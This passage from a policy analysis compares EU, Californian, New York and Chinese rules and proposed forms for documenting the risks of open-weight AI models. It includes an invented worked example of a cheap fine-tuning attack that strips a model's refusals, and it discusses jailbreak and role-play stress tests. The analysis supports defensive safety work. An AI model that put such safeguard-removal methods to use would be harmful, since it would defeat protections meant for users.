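| Documentation of capabilities and limitations | companies building the model into their own systems | no |
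| A copyright policy | no set recipient | yes |
| A summary of the training content | the public | yes |

Risk information goes mainly in the first two documents, which open-source developers can skip. The only document developers must publish describes the training data. The authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential material, so people who download a model may never see the test results in its technical documentation.

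The European Commission explains how it interprets these rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Uploading a model to a public site such as Hugging Face counts as putting it on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and the developer, not the site, is responsible. A developer outside the EU can avoid some of these duties by clearly ruling out use in the EU. If another company then brings the model into the EU as part of its own product, that company takes on the duties.

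The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, test models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a recall, but for an open-weight model this could only stop new downloads from places the developer controls. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

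### Who counts as open source?

To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to use a suitable licence, charge nothing and publish certain information.

The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. According to the European Commission, a licence doesn't qualify if it limits use to research or requires special permission once a product has many users. But a licence may forbid particular uses that seriously threaten public safety or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate. A model can therefore be open source under EU law without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

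The ban on charging also covers compulsory collection of personal data, which the guidelines treat as a kind of payment unless it serves only the model's security. The Apertus team collects downloaders' email addresses partly to send updates. If the updates are all about security, the team has a good argument for keeping its exemption, but otherwise the exemption may be in doubt. The Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a university release might fall outside it. It would be a pity if the rule discouraged email lists that developers could use to send warnings.

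Finally, the developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The guidelines say the usage information should cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations. For most open models, this is the closest EU law comes to requiring a public risk statement.

This requirement is weak. The information has to be specific enough for people to use, modify and share the model, but they would need much more detail to check a claim about its safety. A developer could plausibly argue that "may produce inaccurate information" counts as describing a limitation. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

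### People who modify someone else's model

Makers of a derivative model take on the duties only if they change the original substantially. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the makers can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for the largest models. Makers who take on the duties have to document only their changes.

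The Commission expected few modifications to use enough computing to trigger duties under Article 53. But a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so someone who does this deliberately and uploads the result has no duty under that article to mention it.

### Models with systemic risk

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

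The Act's preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and economic growth, and that publishing the weights and related information already makes them transparent. These benefits wouldn't make a very dangerous model safer, which is probably why the exemption doesn't cover such models.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It then has to test the model, including with attempts to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. (The last duty makes little sense for weights that anyone can download, although it could still matter before release.)

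The developer can argue that its model should be left out because it is less capable than the most advanced ones. But the guidelines rule out any argument that safeguards have made the model safe enough to leave out. That is sensible for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus postponed duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but it changed only the procedure for assessing codes of practice in the chapter on general-purpose models. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, also reports that the Omnibus did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models.

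One part of the Omnibus could affect what developers of image models write. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and those that can foreseeably be used for it and lack reasonable safeguards. Developers don't have to publish anything under the ban, but they would be wise to have test results ready because, under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they are up to date and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the problem.

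It is less clear how the ban applies to a file of weights. The ban covers systems, not models on their own, and depends on what a system can do "without requiring significant technical modification". People who make such images often fine-tune an open model first, and a court would have to decide whether fine-tuning counts as a significant modification.

From 2 December 2027, a company that builds some types of high-risk system must have a written agreement with the supplier of the model inside it. The agreement must set out the information and help the company needs. The Act exempts most open-source components from this rule, but not general-purpose models. Open-weight developers seldom know who has downloaded their models, let alone sign agreements with those users, so it is hard to see how the rule will work in practice.

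### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US law on the safety of the most advanced models. The law applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, whether or not they release the weights.

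Developers that also have more than $500 million in revenue have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, update it every year, and send their risk assessments to the state, according to ZwillGen (2025). The law also requires public transparency reports. Because the law is about catastrophic risks, a developer could comply fully without telling people who download its model how often it invents court cases.

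New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed it in December 2025 and the final amendments on 27 March 2026. It will apply to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. The Department of Financial Services will enforce it and can write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

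An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act might have covered more open-weight developers. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, written before the final amendments, describes a definition that also included smaller models with abilities similar to those of a larger model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's law in defining which models it covers.

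On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and New York completed its amendments three months later.

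### China

According to *Beyond the Binary*, a think-tank report on open-weight policy (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. The rules mainly concern content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The report doesn't describe any duty to publish safety tests with the weights, so DeepSeek or Z.AI could follow the rules and still leave the risk section of a model card empty.

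### Three releases

The following cases are invented. A common estimate of the computing used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the estimate counts only those.

Suppose a student takes an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of medical questions. Training the original model took about 7 × 10^23 operations, and the fine-tuning took about 5 × 10^18. To reach a third of the original training compute, the student would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many. Neither the EU's rules for models nor the two state laws require the student to write anything, even if the fine-tuning has made the model's medical advice worse.

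Suppose a company releases a model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Training took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models but below the one for systemic risk. The company needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, and it has to publish the model's limitations to keep its exemption. The US laws don't apply. Ten million downloads wouldn't change the EU duties unless the Commission decided that the model's impact justified classifying it as a systemic-risk model.

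If the company used a research-only licence instead, it would lose the exemption and have to prepare the technical documentation and the documentation for other companies. It wouldn't have to publish either, but it would probably post the documentation for other companies online, because it can't easily send a document to every business that builds on a publicly downloadable model.

**A frontier model.** A larger company releases a model that uses 100 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 50 trillion tokens. Training it took 3 × 10^25 operations, so all the EU's duties apply, but the US ones still don't. If the company doubled both numbers, training would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and California's law would apply too.

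| Release | Document about risk | Who must receive it | Must it be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuned model | none | nobody | no |
| Mid-sized model, Apache 2.0 | capabilities and limitations | everyone | yes |
| Frontier model, 3 × 10^25 | test results | AI Office, on request | no |
| | capabilities and limitations | companies building on the model | no |
| | reports of serious incidents | AI Office | no |
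| Frontier model, 1.2 × 10^26, revenue above $500 million | the three EU documents above | as above | no |
| | safety framework and transparency report | everyone | yes |
| | assessments of catastrophic risk | State of California | no |

The EU therefore requires mid-sized developers to publish their models' limitations to qualify for the exemption. Frontier developers can't qualify, so that condition doesn't apply to them. They have to write far more, and regulators can check it, but people who download the models may not see much of it.

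### Do compute thresholds catch the right models?

Compute thresholds can miss important models because training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, so an open-weight model below the American threshold could match an older one above it. Özcan and colleagues similarly treat the number of parameters as a useful but imperfect sign of a model's abilities and risks.

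Under the state laws, a company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, so it keeps some duties if its later models fall below the threshold. An open-weight developer that has never trained such a model has no duties under these laws.

The EU's lower threshold covers more models, but probably not DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model it built R1 on, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10^24 operations. R1's further training would have had to use about twice that much to bring the total to the EU's threshold of 10^25. Casper and colleagues considered R1 close to the frontier, and outsiders found it very easy to jailbreak. The Commission could still add such a model to the systemic-risk group, but only case by case.

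Compute thresholds still have advantages. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts, and can't lower the figure by choosing a test on which the model does badly. A capability threshold would encourage developers to choose such tests, unless an outside body ran the testing. The EU's combination of a fixed threshold and a power to make exceptions therefore seems better than a fixed threshold alone.

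Outsiders can't easily tell which developers are covered. Open weights make training compute easier to estimate because anyone can count the parameters, but the developer may not reveal the number of training tokens.

The revenue test can also miss a well-funded start-up that trains a very large model before it earns much. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose serious catastrophic risks in future and may then require new legislation.

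### Should open releases be exempt?

The best argument for the exemption is that individuals upload most of the models on Hugging Face, and few of them could prepare documentation for a regulator. If required to, many would probably stop publishing or exclude the EU, and downloaders would lose useful models without learning more about the remaining ones. Regulators would also struggle to read so many documents.

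Open-weight models may also bring a large economic benefit, but the evidence is indirect. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and that open-source software could contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. They acknowledge that few studies look at open-weight models in particular.

The EU's argument that open models are already transparent is only partly convincing. Anyone can test the weights, which is more than a closed service allows, but the weights don't show which tests the developer ran or what went wrong in them. The Commission accepts a similar point about training data. It keeps the copyright and training-summary duties for open models because an open licence may reveal little about the data.

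The argument against the exemption is that documentation matters more when the developer can't withdraw the model or watch how people use it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, with very little testing, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. They would require developers to show that more capable models are safe enough before releasing them openly, whatever the licence. Chae and colleagues want hosting sites and developers to adopt a standard safety card, partly because existing laws apply mainly to models above the compute thresholds.

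Exempting open-weight developers from giving documentation to the regulator is easier to defend than exempting them from giving information to companies that build on their models. Those companies need to know a model's weaknesses at least as much as customers of a closed service do. The Commission's condition about limitations partly meets this need, and has the advantage that the information must be public. It would be more useful if the Commission required developers to report the failures they had found in testing, or to state that they hadn't tested the model.

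## Would the proposed reporting forms produce checkable statements?

Most of the forms that regulators and researchers have proposed would not produce checkable statements. The EU's safety and security report has the clearest requirement for results detailed enough for someone to repeat the tests, but it goes to a regulator. A safety card designed by researchers allows checkable answers but also accepts vague ones. The other forms either accept a generic sentence in most of their risk fields or have hardly any risk fields.

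### The EU's documentation form

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. It includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, whose recommended answer lengths add up to about 3,000 words, including 400 on the steps of training. Developers also report the energy used in training to two significant figures. But the form has no field for what the model gets wrong, which hazards the developer considered or how the model did on a safety test.

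A few fields come close to producing checkable statements. The developer links to its acceptable use policy or writes that it has none. It describes either the intended uses or the forbidden ones, and "coding and office work" would be enough. It can enter "N/A" if a list of uses would conflict with the licence. In another field, the developer describes any methods it used to detect unsuitable training data, such as child sexual abuse material. "We filtered web pages for illegal content" would be a sufficient answer, because the developer doesn't have to report how much material the filter removed or missed. The field on bias in the training data has the same weakness.

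The recommended length for the field on unsuitable data is 400 words, and a developer that writes that much will probably include something specific. But developers give their answers on unsuitable data and bias only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request, and not to companies that build on the model.

The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, which accompanies the form, also lets those companies ask the developer for any further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The developer should normally answer within 14 days. This could work better than a form, since a company selling software to law firms can ask whether the model invents court cases. But the company has to know what to ask, and nobody else sees the answer. The AI Office can also request additional information, which could include test results. The chapter encourages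 developers to consider publishing what they have documented, but doesn't require it.

Most open-source developers are exempt from all this.

### The EU's safety and security report

Developers of models with systemic risk who sign the Code also write a far more demanding document, the Safety and Security Model Report, described in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They must give the AI Office all test results relevant to systemic risk and explain the tasks, how they scored the answers and how they drew out the model's full abilities. The tests must be reproducible. Thinking Machines' sentence about Inkling, "We applied mitigations to reduce risks before release", would not be enough, because the report must describe every safety measure and its limitations.

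The developer also includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test. Five are too few to confirm a score. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, the chance that five random answers include at least one failure is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

But the examples would show what the developer counted as a refusal, which a percentage can't, and the AI Office can ask for more.

Another field is for the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The STREAM checklist, by McCaslin and colleagues, has a similar item on what result would prove a conclusion wrong. A developer that defends a release by arguing that its model isn't very capable would have to say what discovery would undermine that argument.

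Some fields are looser. A risk estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate". The chapter doesn't set a minimum number of test questions, although it mentions "large enough sample sizes" as one sign of a sound test. The report must cover four hazards: biological and similar weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Developers add other hazards only if they identify them as systemic, so the report might omit a model's tendency to give bad medical advice.

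For open weights, the most useful requirement is that testers be as skilled as the people who might misuse the model. The chapter lists fine-tuning as one way to draw out a model's abilities. Developers must also stress-test their safeguards, for example with fine-tuning attacks, and the testing must be more thorough the more their case for release depends on those safeguards.

The timetable suits closed models better than open-weight ones. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. Until then, the office has an interim version with the reasons for going ahead but not necessarily the test results. If those results were alarming, the developer could still withdraw a closed model, but people could already have been downloading an open-weight model for three weeks.

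The public sees much less. Developers publish a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, and only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They don't have to publish a summary if the model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference can be a model that went on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, if the developer knows it well and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. This exemption could cover quite a few open-weight releases, since many are less capable than the most advanced models.

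### California's transparency report

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* calls for frontier developers to publish a report on each new model. The basic version has seven items, none of them about a hazard or a test: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

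Large frontier developers add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else they did under their published safety framework. The following would probably satisfy the first three:

> We assessed the model for catastrophic risk under our framework and found the risk acceptable. No outside evaluators took part.

The bill that became the law "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025). The framework makes up for this a little, because it has to describe the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model dangerous. A reader can at least compare the summary with what the developer said it would do.

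The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could push developers towards vagueness, because vague statements are hard to prove false. But California exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer shouldn't be penalised for honestly reporting a refusal rate that later turns out to be slightly wrong. This partly addresses the fear of legal exposure that some developers give as a reason for writing little.

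California's rules handle secrecy better than the EU's public summary does. A developer can redact trade secrets or details that would endanger public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. A reader therefore knows that a test exists, even if its questions are secret. The developer must also keep the full version for five years.

### A safety card for open weights

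Chae and colleagues designed their card for models on public sites such as Hugging Face. Its central table lists five situations: a direct harmful request, a reworded one, role-play, a conversation that escalates gradually, and a jailbreak. The developer describes the behaviour it observed in each. These situations are sensible choices because a developer that reported a percentage for each couldn't hide a weakness to role-play behind a good score on direct requests.

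But the table doesn't require percentages, so every row could read "usually refuses". The fields below it record the size of the test set, the type of judge and the date only once for all five situations, so a test set of 1,000 prompts could contain 960 direct requests and ten prompts for each of the other four situations. The card has no field for the system prompt or for how often the model refuses harmless requests.

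Much of the card consists of tick boxes, such as "Refuses suicide method requests". With open weights, anyone can try to disprove such a claim, but the card doesn't say how many failures would make it false. Adding "refused __ of __ requests" beside each box would solve this problem and take up little space.

The section on open-weight risks is similarly mixed. One box reads "No technical mechanism exists to enforce usage constraints", which is generic because it is true of practically any downloadable model. Two other fields are much better. In these, the developer reports how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards and which method works best, but only if it ran such a test. Naming the method might help an attacker a little, although a category such as "fine-tuning" would reveal almost nothing.

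Chae and colleagues make standard benchmark scores optional on their proposed card. They put more weight on a model's origins, because a model trained on another model's output may inherit its behavior. To complete the card, Thinking Machines, for example, would have needed to state which models generated Inkling's synthetic training data. They also worry about "safetywashing", in which companies report impressive numbers that have little to do with safety.

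These reasons justify asking about a model's origins, but not making scores optional. Origins suggest which weaknesses to look for, but only a test can show whether the model has them. Chae and colleagues limit the harm of optional scores by strongly recommending the table of five situations, though a developer could complete that table without giving any numbers.

The card's best feature may be its space for listing what the developer didn't test. It has boxes for gaps such as other languages and use with tools, and a blank field for others. Reuel and colleagues found no release reports that disclosed such gaps, perhaps partly because nobody had asked developers to.

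Tse and colleagues offer guidance rather than a form, but they are firmer about tampering. They write that worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning "should be treated as a necessary step for open-weight release". They also recommend that developers repeat the affected tests after any important change to the model's training data, tools or release method.

### Bills of materials

Erfan and colleagues created machine-readable bills of materials with a tool from the software-security group OWASP. The tool scores each one out of 100 for completeness. In the fields for safety risks and limitations, "May generate harmful content" earns the same score as a page of results.

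The format is still useful for other purposes. A company that runs 200 models could search their inventories for every model built on a base model with a known flaw, which would be slow with ordinary model cards. The inventory can also include the location of a safety test, if the developer ran one.

Here is how the five compare:

| | EU documentation form | EU safety and security report | California transparency report | Safety card | Bill of materials |
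|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | experts appointed by the European Commission | experts appointed by the European Commission | California Legislature | Chae and colleagues | OWASP |
| Status | voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | law | proposal | open-source tool |
| Who sees it | authorities on request; companies building on the model see part | AI Office; public may get a summary | public, with redactions | public | anyone who runs the tool |
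| Hazard | no | yes | catastrophic risks, large developers only | yes | one general field |
| Test method | no | yes | not specified | in part | not specified |
| Sample size | no | not by name | no | yes | not specified |
| Result | no | yes | summary, large developers only | yes, but numbers optional | not specified |
| Limits | only if a company asks | yes | no | yes, including what was not tested | one general field |
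| Tests under tampering | no | yes | no | if the developer ran any | no |
| Updates | when the information changes | when the case for release weakens; usually every six months for the most capable models | with each new or substantially modified model | asks for last update and next review | when someone runs the tool again |

### One field, filled in twice

Suppose a developer wants to report how well its safeguards survive fine-tuning. The shortest answer would be:

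> Fine-tuning can remove this model's safeguards.

A full answer, again for an invented model, might be:

> The developer fine-tuned Example-8B-Instruct version 1.1 on 500 harmful questions with answers, for 200 steps of 10 examples each. This was the cheapest of three attacks; renting the hardware cost $14. The model refused 950 of the 1,000 requests in requests.csv before fine-tuning and 40 afterwards (4%; 95% Wilson interval 3.0% to 5.4%), by the same scoring rules. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 68% to 66%. The file attack.yaml contains the settings, and researchers can request the 500 examples. The developer did not try editing the weights directly.

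The knowledge score matters because an attack that ruins the model isn't much use to the attacker. A hospital that read the full answer could see that its own staff might accidentally weaken the safeguards in an afternoon of fine-tuning, and plan to retest the model afterwards. The short answer would probably not prompt anyone to do that, since it applies to nearly every open model.

The EU's safety and security report is the only one of the five forms on which a developer could not give just the short answer. The full answer would be a start, but the developer would also have to include random examples of the model's responses and the other tests on which its case depends. The public summary could still contain only the short answer.

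The safety card would accept both answers. The short one amounts to ticking the box "Model can be fine-tuned to bypass safeguards", though the developer is supposed to have confirmed this by testing. The bill of materials would also accept both, with no distinction between them. A large developer in California could include either in its summary if the tests were part of its assessment of catastrophic risk. The EU's documentation form has no place for either.

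### The American draft standard

NIST, the US standards agency, is working on templates for documents that developers publish with models and datasets. The current draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), describes a voluntary standard. Its requirements would apply only to organisations that claim to meet them, and the claim would be valid only if the document met them. Outsiders could check such a claim, because it would be false if the document left out a required field.

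How much the proposed documentation standard would help with risk statements depends on what it requires developers to report about tests. In its *Extended Outline* (2025), NIST asked reviewers how the templates should incorporate descriptions of testing, and it has been preparing a separate draft standard on testing. If the final templates leave the details to that standard, a developer could comply with the documentation standard without reporting any test in enough detail for others to repeat it.

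The draft covers a model's design and weights but not the filters around it. Amironesei and Dunietz say they left whole AI systems for later because practices for documenting them are less mature. An advocacy group had pressed for more guidance on whole systems, according to the CADE Project's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The narrow scope has an advantage for open weights, because people who download a model can switch off its filter, and a safety score for the model alone still describes what they have. But a developer that publishes a good filter with its model should have somewhere to report it.

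NIST accepted comments on the draft until 16 September 2026 and has said that the next version may be the last. It then plans to submit the text to the US committee that takes part in international AI standards, which could change it further.

### Do forms change what developers write?

There is little direct evidence on whether the proposed forms would produce checkable statements. No study seems to have compared the same developers' risk statements before and after they began using one of these forms, and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months.

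The oldest form, Hugging Face's template, has had discouraging results: it put a risk heading on tens of thousands of model cards whose uploaders wrote nothing under it. In bills of materials, Erfan and colleagues found the required fields complete and most of the others weak or missing. But the required fields cover the basic structure needed to identify a model, which the software fills in automatically, so the finding doesn't show whether developers would describe a hazard if a form required it.

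In late 2025, Casper and colleagues compared ten open-weight developers whose models are heavily downloaded. Four of them are on the European Commission's list of signatories to the EU's Code, published in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025): Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other six, Alibaba, DeepSeek, LG, Nvidia, Z.AI and the makers of LLaDA, are not on the list. Meta, which was not among the ten, isn't on it either. A developer that hasn't signed must still obey the Act if it applies, but can show its compliance in its own way.

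All four signatories of the Code had written something about choosing training data for safety, compared with two of the other six developers. Three of the four signatories' models came out before the Code did, so it is more likely that developers who already disclosed more were readier to sign than that the Code caused the difference. A fair test of the Code's effect would compare how much each group's model cards change from now on.

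Forms seem to work better when someone reads the answers and follows up. Companies' scores on the Transparency Index rose after Wan and colleagues let them respond to the drafts, so they evidently had information they hadn't published, or had published where no one could find it. But those companies knew the index would rank them publicly, whereas a developer filling in a form for the AI Office is trying to avoid a fine.

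Developers can also change their practices without a reporting form. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI, which helped write their guidance, let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. As of the 2025 comparison, Z.AI hadn't mentioned releasing models in stages.

Incident reports under the Code could eventually provide better evidence on whether disclosure reduces harm. The European Commission asks developers of systemic-risk models to name the model involved in a serious incident, describe the chain of events and analyse the cause, including the inputs. Public incident databases often omit the name of the company. However, the reports go to regulators, so researchers would need access to them. A developer that publishes its weights may also never hear of an incident involving its model.

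### Would developers just tick the boxes?

The proposed forms would probably produce checkable statements wherever a tick or a stock phrase is enough. Li and colleagues suggest that companies may have responded similarly, with stock phrases, to the SEC's guidance on cybersecurity warnings.

Chae and colleagues accept that developers can disclose information just for show, and argue that forms should therefore focus on safety outcomes rather than lists of measures. Their own card follows this advice only in places. An unticked box on the card is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the model failed the test or that the developer didn't run it. For some subjects, such as medical advice, the card includes a separate question about whether the developer tested the model, and it could include one for every subject.

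A shorter form might produce better answers, because a tired developer faced with dozens of boxes may tick them all. If a form asked only for the three most serious failures in testing, with the number of attempts and failures for each, a stock disclaimer would obviously not answer the question. The form would have to accept "we did not test this" as an answer, or smaller developers would be tempted to invent results.

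Amironesei and Dunietz suggest that superficial documentation may still do more good than none, for example by building trust. For risk statements, that trust could be a drawback. A reader who trusts a model more because its card has a full page of ticked boxes may be worse off than one who sees an empty section and decides to test the model.

### Who checks the answers?

The EU goes furthest in involving outside evaluators. Under the European Commission's Code, both the developer and independent evaluators must test a systemic-risk model. Independent testing isn't required if the model is no riskier than a reference model, or if the developer searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The report includes the evaluators' findings where confidentiality allows. A developer also promises not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules after the release, and normally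 can't delay their publications by more than 30 business days. These protections matter for open weights because Casper and colleagues found that some developers' licence terms discourage outsiders from trying to break safeguards. California only requires developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved, and they may report no involvement.

The AI Office needs enough staff to read the reports. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. With too few staff, the office might do little more than confirm that each report has arrived, and developers would soon notice that their reports were getting little scrutiny.

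With open-weight models, outsiders can do some of the checking for the regulator. If the full answer about Example-8B were public, a university could repeat the attack for $14 plus a few hours' labor. Outside checks on self-reported results would then be cheap, at least for hazards where publishing the method is safe.

Claims about training data remain the hardest to check. Erfan and colleagues describe tools that create a signed record during training, with a digital fingerprint of each dataset. Such a record could show that a developer hadn't swapped the data afterwards, but not that a filter had caught every dangerous text. The developer would still have to test the model for dangerous knowledge.
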